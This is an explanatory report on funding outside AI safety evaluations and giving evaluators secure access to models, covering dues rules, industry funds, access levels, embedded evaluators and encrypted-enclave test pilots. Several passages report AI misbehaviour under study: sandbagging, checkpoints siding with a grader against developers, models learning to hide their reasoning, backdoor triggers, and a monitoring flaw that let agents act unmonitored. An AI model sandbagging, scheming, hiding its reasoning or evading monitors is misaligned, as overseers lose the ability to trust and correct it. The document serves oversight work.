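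Olson and Zeckhauser thought small allies usually had the advantage in bargaining within an alliance, because a large country that withheld its own forces would hurt itself most. Evaluators bargaining with AI developers are in the opposite position, because a developer that refuses an evaluator access can still test the model itself or choose someone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks this would change only if the law required outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

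A larger evaluator would be harder to rush, but it might depend on the developer in other ways. The consulting firm Accenture has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and it has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses.

The small number of evaluators limits how much testing even a generous developer can arrange. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, says there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. If several developers want biological tests in the same month, they will compete for the same few specialists.

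### What this implies for competing developers

No known public account shows how much work each member of a developers' consortium does, but the theory gives some idea of where free riding is most likely.

A developer would do much of the testing of its own model without a consortium, because faults can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. It has less reason to pay for a practice network that its rivals will also use, so this is the expense the largest developer is most likely to end up covering for everyone.

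Cross-testing also brings private benefits. A company may test a rival's model thoroughly to learn about the competition, much as allies who distrust each other keep larger armies. But it might also hold back its best tests so that the rival can't use them to improve.

A developer with less money may value shared testing more than a richer one does. A smaller company that sells to hospitals could lose its whole business after one serious failure, while a larger one with many products might survive. The smaller company might then do more of the shared work, even though it has less to spend.

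A consortium could find out who carries most of the load by recording from the start what each member contributes in hours, computing and tests, and which models it opens to others. It would also need to know how many qualified testers each member employs. Otherwise Alder's ten testers would look like a bigger effort than Selat's four, even if Selat had committed a larger share of its testers.

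## Deciding who pays for the testing

A record of contributions shows how the members share the burden, but they still have to agree on how they should share it. A sensible rule depends on what the tests cost and which costs recur with each new model. Developers and researchers have published many figures for the cost of computing, but few for staff time or for human comparison groups, in which people attempt the same tasks as the model.

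### What evaluations cost

A small test can cost very little to run. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computers in a series of contests that used $194 worth of model time in total. Tests in which an agent works for hours are much more expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports costs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Running nine models through nine tests once cost about $40,000, and doing so eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats can change the results a great deal. On one test, the success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed all eight times.

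Most of the leaderboard's tests measure ordinary skills such as coding and web browsing. Hacking tests for agents use computing in much the same way, so these prices are a reasonable guide to their computing costs.

The cost also depends on which model is being tested. Hugging Face compares two models that were priced at $15 and $0.10 per million input tokens. The government institutes' hacking exercise of July 2025 allowed up to about 6 billion tokens. At those prices, that many input tokens would cost $90,000 for the more expensive model and $600 for the cheaper one, and output tokens cost more.

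These figures leave out most of the human work. The costs reported in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested AI agents on security tasks, exclude servers, storage and the time analysts spent reviewing results. METR published one of the few prices for skilled labour, assuming $150 an hour when it compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two experienced contributors and asked an AI model for an estimate. Both methods suggested that each 1% of extra speed takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, though METR called the figure very uncertain.

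METR's hourly rate of $150 gives a rough idea of the other labour costs. In RE-Bench, a METR test with seven AI research tasks, human experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost about $85,000 if they used all the time. The institutes' July 2025 exercise on data leaks and fraud produced 1,404 records for each model. At ten minutes a record, reading one model's records would take 234 hours and cost about $35,000.

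| Item | Price | Returns with each new model? |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, processor time for one run | $140–$840 | Yes |
| PaperBench (repeating the work of 20 research papers), one run with automatic grading | About $9,500 | Yes |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one run of nine tests | About $4,400 per model | Yes |
| The same nine tests, eight runs | About $36,000 per model | Yes |
| Reading 1,404 agent records | About $35,000 (estimate) | Yes |
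| RE-Bench, human comparison group | About $85,000 (estimate) | No, while the tasks stay the same |

Practice networks and expert-written questions are also one-off costs, at least until the group needs harder ones. The running costs can recur more often than models are released, because developers also test unfinished versions during training. The group therefore has to decide whether its budget covers those versions or only the released version.

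Hugging Face argues that the field keeps paying for the same results. A developer runs a test but publishes only a score, which others can't build on, so academics, an auditor and a journalist each run it again. Researchers have cut the computing needed for some fixed question sets a hundredfold with little effect on the ranking of models. For agent tests, the best reduction Hugging Face found was about 3.5-fold. Sharing full records of the runs would therefore save a testing group more money on agent tests than on fixed question sets, which are already cheap to run.

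The shortage of testers also affects METR, which has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

### Rules for contributions

| Rule | Effect on small members | How members can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal dues | Heaviest for their size; may keep them out | Sister companies share one membership; large members set dues that small rivals can't afford |
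| Dues by revenue | Light | Record AI income under another product or subsidiary |
| Dues by revenue with a floor and a cap | The floor can be heavy for the very smallest | Large members press for a low cap |
| Payment per model tested | Light for a company with few models, but each model costs as much as a giant's | Submit fewer models, or call a new model an update |
| Pooled fund | Can spare them entirely | Pay late, or steer grants to work the donor needed anyway |
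| In-kind contributions | Lets them join without cash, but may take scarce staff | Overvalue old tests or idle computers |

A pooled fund mainly settles who spends the money, so it still needs one of the other rules, or voluntary gifts, to fill it.

Suppose four companies have to raise $12 million a year for joint testing. Their annual revenues are $60 billion, $30 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion, and they submit four, three, three and two models. In the last column, the companies split $9 million for staff and test-building according to revenue, and pay a fee of $250,000 per model for running costs.

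| Revenue | Equal dues | By revenue | Cap of $6m, floor of $0.5m | Per model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60bn | $3m | $7.2m | $6m | $4m | $6.4m |
| $30bn | $3m | $3.6m | $4.34m | $3m | $3.45m |
| $8bn | $3m | $0.96m | $1.16m | $3m | $1.47m |
| $2bn | $3m | $0.24m | $0.5m | $2m | $0.68m |

Equal dues of $3 million take 0.005% of the largest company's revenue and 0.15% of the smallest's, a share 30 times as large. The smallest company could probably still afford them, but a start-up or an outside evaluator with eight testers could not. A group that wants such members needs to charge them a much lower fee or none.

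The two companies in the middle pay for most of what the cap saves the largest member. The cap lowers the largest member's dues by $1.2 million compared with dues based only on revenue. The floor raises $0.26 million of that from the smallest member, and the middle two pay the remaining $0.94 million. They pay about 0.0145% of their revenue, while the largest pays 0.01%. A cap makes the group less dependent on one company, but the members should know how it shifts the dues.

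The mixed rule matches the costs most closely, because a member that submits another model pays for the extra runs while everyone shares the cost of the practice network. The fee per model should stay low, though, because at $1 million a model, a company could save money by leaving its riskiest model untested.

"Revenue" also needs a definition. A company that earns most of its money from advertising will want to count only its AI sales, but those are hard to separate when the AI is bundled with office software. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest charging each company 0.05% of its capital spending on AI instead, in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They estimate this would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. The charge would also apply to companies that spend heavily before they sell anything. But a developer that rents its computers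 has little capital spending, so part of its share would fall on the cloud company that bought them.

In-kind contributions are hard to price. If a member lends idle computers and the group credits them at the full rental price, the member gets a large discount on its dues at little cost. A group can limit this by giving credit only for things it has asked for, at prices it set beforehand. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, has a non-profit community that charges no fee but expects members to give time, talent or assets to at least one project, and a separate industry association that charges dues.

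### The Frontier Model Forum and its fund

The Frontier Model Forum relies on fees from its members. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. The Forum has not published a formula for its fees, but these figures are consistent with equal dues of $500,000, paid by four founders in the first year and six members in the second. The Forum's 2024 tax filing, reproduced on the website Siviq, also shows that it was owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which would match one member's dues.

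Those dues didn't pay for evaluations that year. The Forum spent about $1.03 million, including $402,000 on salaries and benefits and $202,000 on legal fees, and made no grants. Money for tests came from the AI Safety Fund, a separate pool started in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it, as did philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The annual report puts the fund's total at $12 million, while the fund's page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, puts it at more than $10 million.

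The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. SecureBio used its grant to write the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that check whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts about bacterial weapons. When the annual report came out, the prompts were still awaiting a safety review before publication.

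A second round of grants, late in 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals. The recipients included Apollo Research, for software that monitors AI agents for scheming, and the University of Illinois, for tests of agents' hacking ability. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund had asked for these proposals late in 2024, about a year before it named the winners. A year's wait is acceptable for basic research but too long for testing a model that a company plans to release next month.

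The two rounds leave less than $3 million of the $12 million, before any administrative costs. The Forum says it will spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to research. The published grants appear to pay for new tests and methods. None is clearly for running those tests on each new model, so members or evaluators have to find that money elsewhere.

### SEMATECH and FINRA

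Fourteen American chip companies founded SEMATECH in 1987 to catch up with Japanese manufacturers. Its budget was about $200 million a year, of which members had to provide at least half, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow describe the dues as 1% of a member's chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Companies with chip sales above $1.5 billion therefore paid a lower rate. A firm with sales of $20 million would have owed 5%, which could easily have kept it from joining.

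Member companies also lent about 60% of the technical staff, usually on two-year assignments, according to GAO's *Federal Research*. A large chip maker could spare engineers for that long, but an AI developer with three biology testers could not.

The National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) discusses a study in which Irwin and Klenow also estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year. One would expect such a cut if the consortium had replaced duplicated work. In a testing group, a similar cut could be a saving if members stopped repeating each other's tests, or a warning sign if they stopped checking their own models.

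Federal money helped start SEMATECH, but its board voted in July 1994 to continue without federal funding, according to *SEMATECH 1987--1997*. By then the American semiconductor industry had recovered. Members could also use the manufacturing research in their own factories, which gave them a private reason to keep paying. Safety tests may give participants less of a private reason to pay.

The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on FINRA, a brokerage regulator that takes no taxpayers' money. Most of FINRA's income comes from three fees, which depend on a firm's revenue, trading and number of registered staff. In 2024, the revenue fee was $1,200 on the first $1 million and 0.1215% on revenue between $1 million and $25 million (FINRA, 2024). A firm with revenue of $25 million would have paid $30,360, or about 0.12%, while a firm with revenue of $100,000 would have paid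 the $1,200 minimum, or 1.2%.

Using three fees makes the system harder to game, because a firm that finds a way to report less revenue still pays for its traders and trades. FINRA also has to submit changes for public comment. A 2009 proposal to raise the staff fee and revise the revenue formula drew 745 letters, according to the SEC (2009), which supervises FINRA. When FINRA collected more than it needed, it gave some back. The DESK's *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (2026) reports that FINRA refunded the $1,200 minimum in full and divided the rest of the refund in proportion to firms' other fees.

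An AI group could copy the formula more easily than the compulsory membership behind it. Most brokerage firms must belong to FINRA, so they pay even when they dislike a fee increase, but a developer could leave a voluntary group.

### Whether the largest payer controls the tests

A company that pays half the budget, as the largest member does in the capped example, may press for tests that its models will pass. Koivula and Tlaie point to Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of the fraud. The White House Accord lets each AI company hire its own auditor. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how outside evaluators should be funded.

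Whoever sets the budget for a dangerous-capability test can make a model appear safer without changing the questions, because testers who can afford fewer attempts are more likely to miss an ability. *Beyond Success Rate* stopped any agent that exceeded its spending limit and counted the task as failed. Most successful models finished well below that limit, but a much tighter one would have made them look less capable.

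One answer is to separate votes from dues. Each voting member of the Frontier Model Forum appoints one director, so a company that paid more would not gain more seats. It could still threaten to leave, but members can weaken that threat by committing money several years ahead and building up a reserve. The Forum had net assets of about $975,000 at the end of its first financial year, nearly enough to repeat that year's spending without new dues.

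Koivula and Tlaie would go further and have an independent non-profit choose the assessors and pay them from a common fund. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period so that none came to depend on it. This arrangement would break the direct link between a developer and its tester, provided that the non-profit also decided how many attempts to fund. Donors might still sit on the non-profit's committees. When the AI Safety Fund began, the independent Meridian Institute distributed its money, but company representatives were on the advisory committee, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, an association of AI developers, took over the fund. The Forum now manages grants to organisations that test developers' models, including Apollo Research and SecureBio.

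A government body can manage the money instead. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which gave £27 million to 60 research projects in its first round. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that OpenAI committed about £5.6 million and that Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic also contributed. The project funds research rather than tests of particular models, but it shows that rival companies will contribute to a fund that none of them runs.

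SEMATECH's members planned its research, which made sense because they were its main users. The public and regulators rely on AI safety tests too, so there is a stronger case for keeping funders out of decisions about the testing. Developers still know their own models best, so they could suggest tests and point out mistakes without making the final decisions.

Publishing who paid is the cheapest way to address a conflict of interest, although it doesn't remove the conflict. Under the AEF-1 standard, evaluators should disclose such conflicts, some of which involve no payment. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that checks safety-critical systems, told NPR that people with the right expertise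 will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Banning all such ties would leave few qualified testers, so readers need to know which ties exist and how much money is involved. The AI Safety Fund lists its donors on its public pages, but not how much each one gave.

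## Giving testers secure access to a model

Even a well-funded evaluator can get access to a model only from its developer. Testers with too little access miss the faults they are looking for, but too much access could let someone copy the model or learn how to attack it. Almost all the evidence on how to balance these risks comes from outside evaluators and government institutes. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones, according to OpenAI, so there is no public record of rival developers trying deeper kinds of access.

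### Six levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by how far a tester can see inside a model. With black-box access, the tester can only send requests and read the responses. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers or a limited ability to retrain it, and white-box access is unrestricted. Risks vary widely among black-box arrangements, so it helps to increase access in smaller steps.

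The lowest level of access is the public interface that any customer can use. A tester can use it to check how the product responds to ordinary users, for example whether it refuses dangerous requests in Malay as reliably as in English. The developer reveals nothing it doesn't already sell. However, filters may hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave the tester with too few attempts for a reliable figure.

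A developer can give testers safeguards-off access by switching off its classifiers, the separate programs that screen requests and answers, or by supplying a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. A tester may need both, because a model can refuse a request even when the classifiers are off. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it received the final version and a "railfree" one. A helpful-only model could also help a dishonest tester, or a thief with the tester's password, plan an attack.

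Testers who want to know whether safeguards hold need the exact configuration that customers will get. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly check the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with a weakness and that its own testing campaigns confirmed this version blocked all verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks. That may be true, but nobody outside the company had verified it.

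The next level is visible reasoning and logs. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. METR was able to read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. If a model fails a hacking task, its reasoning may show whether it couldn't find the flaw or found it and decided not to use it. But raw reasoning is also excellent material for distillation. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in scheming, would let testers read it in bulk only on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how much text can leave.

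Logs can include the probability that the model gave to each token in an answer. Suppose a model produces one specific dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who also has the probabilities can multiply them together to calculate that rate in a single pass. This only works for an answer the tester can write down in advance, and the same dangerous advice might come in thousands of wordings. Sharing the probabilities also reveals more about the model than sharing the text alone. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such data revealed details of a model's size and architecture.

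Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model a little further on their own examples. This is useful if the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training did so consistently, even with only one correct example of the task. Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything, so a higher score is weak evidence of sandbagging, but it does show what someone could get out of the model by training it. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, so the developer has to control who can use the retrained copy and who can see the examples used to train it.

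Internal checkpoints are copies of a model saved at various points during training. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model can miss scheming, because the behaviour may appear partway through training and then become harder to see. MINT Research summarises an experiment that Apollo ran on an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with the program that graded it, against the developer's wishes, 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. Apollo had first trained the checkpoints on invented documents, so these percentages don't describe any model that customers used, but testing only the last version would have missed the increase.

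Apollo wants outsiders to see the training data and the developer's decisions as well. Suppose a developer notices disturbing reasoning in a half-trained model and adds training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many corrections the model may have learned to hide its reasons, and only someone who can see the whole series would suspect it. However, a complete record of checkpoints, data and corrections is close to a full set of instructions for building the model.

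Access to the weights is the highest level, and it lets a tester measure and alter what happens inside the model as it works. This helps testers find faults such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A five-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10^20 sequences, far too many to try. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors and jailbreaks. A leak at this level would also be the most damaging.

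### Information and time

A tester may have the right kind of access to a model and still know too little about it to interpret the results. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat information and time as separate parts of access. A developer may share as little as a yes-or-no statement. In one evaluation, OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could infer that it had probably not made a gross mistake, but it couldn't check OpenAI's methods. At the other extreme, a developer can supply full reports and transcripts of its own tests.

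Training data is especially sensitive, but a tester doesn't always have to read it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, demonstrated a way for outsiders to query a non-public training set without seeing the data. A biology tester could use a similar method to count the documents that mention a certain pathogen.

The time available limits how much a tester can do with any level of access. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks, because they have no time to build new tests or repeat failed ones.

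### A private interface

The simplest secure set-up is a private version of the interface that customers use. The developer runs the agreed version of the model on its own servers, opens accounts for named testers, switches off the agreed filters and raises the limit on requests. It records who connects and what they do, and the accounts expire on a fixed date. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public summary, so readers can't tell whether the summary leaves anything out at OpenAI's request.

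A private interface can let testers do more than ask a model questions. Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager described this idea in 2023 and called it structured access. The tester sends in training examples or requests a measurement from inside the model, and the developer's servers run the job and return only the result. This gives testers many of the benefits of having the weights without moving them. Charnock and colleagues think, based mostly on practice in other industries, that such tools, together with contracts and ordinary security measures, can probably contain the risks of deeper access. Outside assessments still mostly used black-box access in 2025, when *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* listed security and confidentiality among the main challenges.

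The developer also has to trust the tester's security. An evaluator that works for several developers could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information that only a small internal group can see, to limit how many of its staff know each secret. A consortium would need a similar system inside each member, because a rival's engineers have more use for what they learn than METR's engineers do.

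### A supervised desk at the developer's office

Some questions concern the developer's own systems as much as the model, and testers can't answer them through an interface. They can instead work at the developer's office. The developer screens the visitors, has them use its own computers, accompanies them and checks what they take away.

Two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to attack the system it uses to monitor its AI agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the computers it lent them never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions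 without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

The exercise is good evidence that outsiders with access to internal code can find faults that a company's own staff missed. METR reported a similar result at Anthropic in March, where a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

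On-site access is also of limited use if the visit is short or the agreed questions are too narrow. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). MINT Research reports that the agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

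### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a longer period, with access closer to what the developer's own staff have. Early in 2026, METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share more non-public information than usual for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined how these rival developers used AI agents internally. METR concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

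In his September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to give outside teams "employee-like access" so they could check whether companies kept their safety promises (reported in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give this access too.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

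Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is a clear improvement on the summer exercise at OpenAI, because readers can at least learn that something was removed and whether METR objects.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
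|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Anthropic still decides which evaluator gets which tier. An evaluator that hopes for a higher tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company, although the right to publish without approval makes it easier to be critical after reaching that tier.

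### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. Much of what the public knows about the agreements comes from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which the AI commentator thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will test for subversion, which here means a model working secretly against its developer's intentions. METR will examine a reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

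| Evaluator | Question | Access | Length and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do OpenAI's models attempt subversion, and would its safeguards detect it? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run did the company's own checks miss? | Checkpoints and records from that run | OpenAI says reports will follow from this first phase |
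| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover the right things? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and staff | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? | Internal workings of models, including during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

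Apollo will check four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't agreed on its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

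Apollo's evaluators depend on OpenAI for much of their evidence. OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect trade secrets, but it agreed not to withhold information simply because it was unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

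Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It can also explain how redactions affect the report. Readers should therefore be able to see roughly where evidence is missing, even if they can't check the evidence themselves.

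OpenAI said the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics say this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that in many cases OpenAI approves members of the evaluators' teams. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and their questions, but notes that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also described the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

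The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee doesn't need the company to choose which colleagues to talk to. The studies may still find serious problems, because METR can set its own priorities and follow up what it finds within the chosen training run, so it isn't restricted to questions OpenAI thought of. But if the most worrying behaviour happened in a different run, METR would need a new agreement to look for it.

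### When the tester also has something to hide

These set-ups all protect the developer's secrets better than the tester's. On a private interface, the tester's questions pass through the developer's servers in readable form, and an embedded evaluator types them on the developer's laptop. The developer might promise not to keep the questions or train on them, but the tester can't easily verify that it has kept this promise.

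Sending the tester the weights instead would put all of the risk on the developer. The team that ran a 2026 pilot knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received a frontier model's unprotected weights so that the evaluator could keep a test secret. Government institutes avoid the problem only when they test models with public weights.

A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is a part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read. A test in an enclave could work like this:

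1. **Agreement.** The developer and the tester approve the code that will run and decide who may receive the result. They each calculate the code's fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. **Isolation.** The machine loads the code into the enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the operator sees only scrambled data.
3. **Attestation.** The processor measures the code's fingerprint and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprint with their own. If either doesn't match, they stop.
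4. **Exchange of keys.** The enclave creates a pair of keys, one to lock data and one to unlock it. The unlocking key never leaves the enclave, and the signed statement includes the locking key. The developer uses the locking key to encrypt the weights, and the tester uses it to encrypt the questions.
5. **Release.** The code unlocks both, runs the test and encrypts the agreed result for its recipient. Nothing else leaves, and the operator then shuts the enclave down.

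The fingerprint check is difficult because the developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets too. A tester who can't read that code doesn't know whether it secretly sends the questions to the developer. OpenMined's solution lets each side black out the secret parts, but those parts can only use functions from an approved list, none of which can access the network. The tester can then approve the code without seeing all of it.

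### The enclave pilots

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute tried the method in 2024. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, instead of a frontier model, and five rows of a public dataset instead of a secret biology test. Transferring the material and running the test took 71 seconds. The trial showed that two organisations could connect their systems in this way. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect confidential material belonging to either side.

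The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in August 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its Gemini 2.5 family. AVERI, a research institute that promotes audits of AI developers, tested it with unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's institute ran a second test with private questions about harmful content in a local context. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the aim to keeping an exam paper from a student until the exam starts.

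The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 processor in Google's cloud. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its own test, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the pilot is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

Encryption probably slowed the computing by less than 5%, though this figure comes from Nvidia's measurements, not the pilot. MINT Research notes that the main burden was the staff time needed for legal agreements and code review. A large developer can assign lawyers and security engineers to this work, but an evaluator with eight employees, like the fictional Selat, would find it much harder. A consortium could help by paying for one set of contracts and code that every member can reuse.

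The pilot also fell short of its own design. Part of Google's code was too hard to rebuild from public components, so the two sides couldn't inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, and outsiders can't reproduce each build of the operating system. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. The pilot protected the questions much better than a promise not to look would have, but AVERI couldn't have proved that Google was unable to see them.

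### What an enclave does not protect against

An enclave keeps data private while the code runs, but it can't make the code correct. If both sides approve a grading program that cuts off long answers, the enclave will still produce the wrong score. The results can also reveal secrets, since a tester who receives full answers can use them for distillation, and a developer who receives a detailed report may be able to guess the questions. The two sides can release less detail, but engineers may then be unable to repair faults.

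Attestation identifies the code, but it doesn't by itself show that the model being tested is the one customers will get. The developer could load a safer version for the test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose also letting users verify that they are talking to a model that complied with the audited standard, and they built a prototype. For this to work with a commercial product, the developer would have to keep running it in protected hardware after the audit.

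Physical access is another weakness. In 2025 academic researchers showed that attaching equipment to a server's memory could defeat the protections of several common processors. In the August pilot, Google supplied both the model and the machine, so the testers bore most of this risk. They could reduce it by using a data centre that neither side runs, though Google would then have to send its encrypted weights there.

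Enclaves also suit some tests much better than others. A fixed list of questions is easy to approve in advance, but a hacking test may need a whole practice network inside the protected area, and a tester who wants to follow up a strange answer with new code needs another approval. The largest models are also a problem because they need many processors, and the pilot team's next goal is encrypted clusters.

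For a multinational group, the most promising use of an enclave may be to run a test that one member can't show to the others. In the earlier example, Alder's biology questions couldn't easily go to Brume's model in France. With an enclave, Brume could supply the computer and the model without reading the questions. Lawyers would still have to check whether sending the questions in encrypted form counts as an export, and Brume would still have to trust that the questions were good.

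### Published minimum standards

The EU code of practice requires developers to give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but it doesn't spell out which kind of access is appropriate. They suggest three levels to fill that gap:

- **AL1** is black-box access with a little information, perhaps for a minor update or a low-risk model.
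- **AL2** adds grey-box access and much more information, for a model that is considerably more capable than the last.
- **AL3** is white-box access with full information, for a very large jump in capability or when the decision to release depends on the result.

Regulators haven't adopted these proposed levels, but the levels are still useful in a contract because "we offer AL2" is easier to check than "we offer deep access". The contract also has to spell out the details. Black-box access, for example, can mean a model with its filters on or off, and testing each version measures something different.

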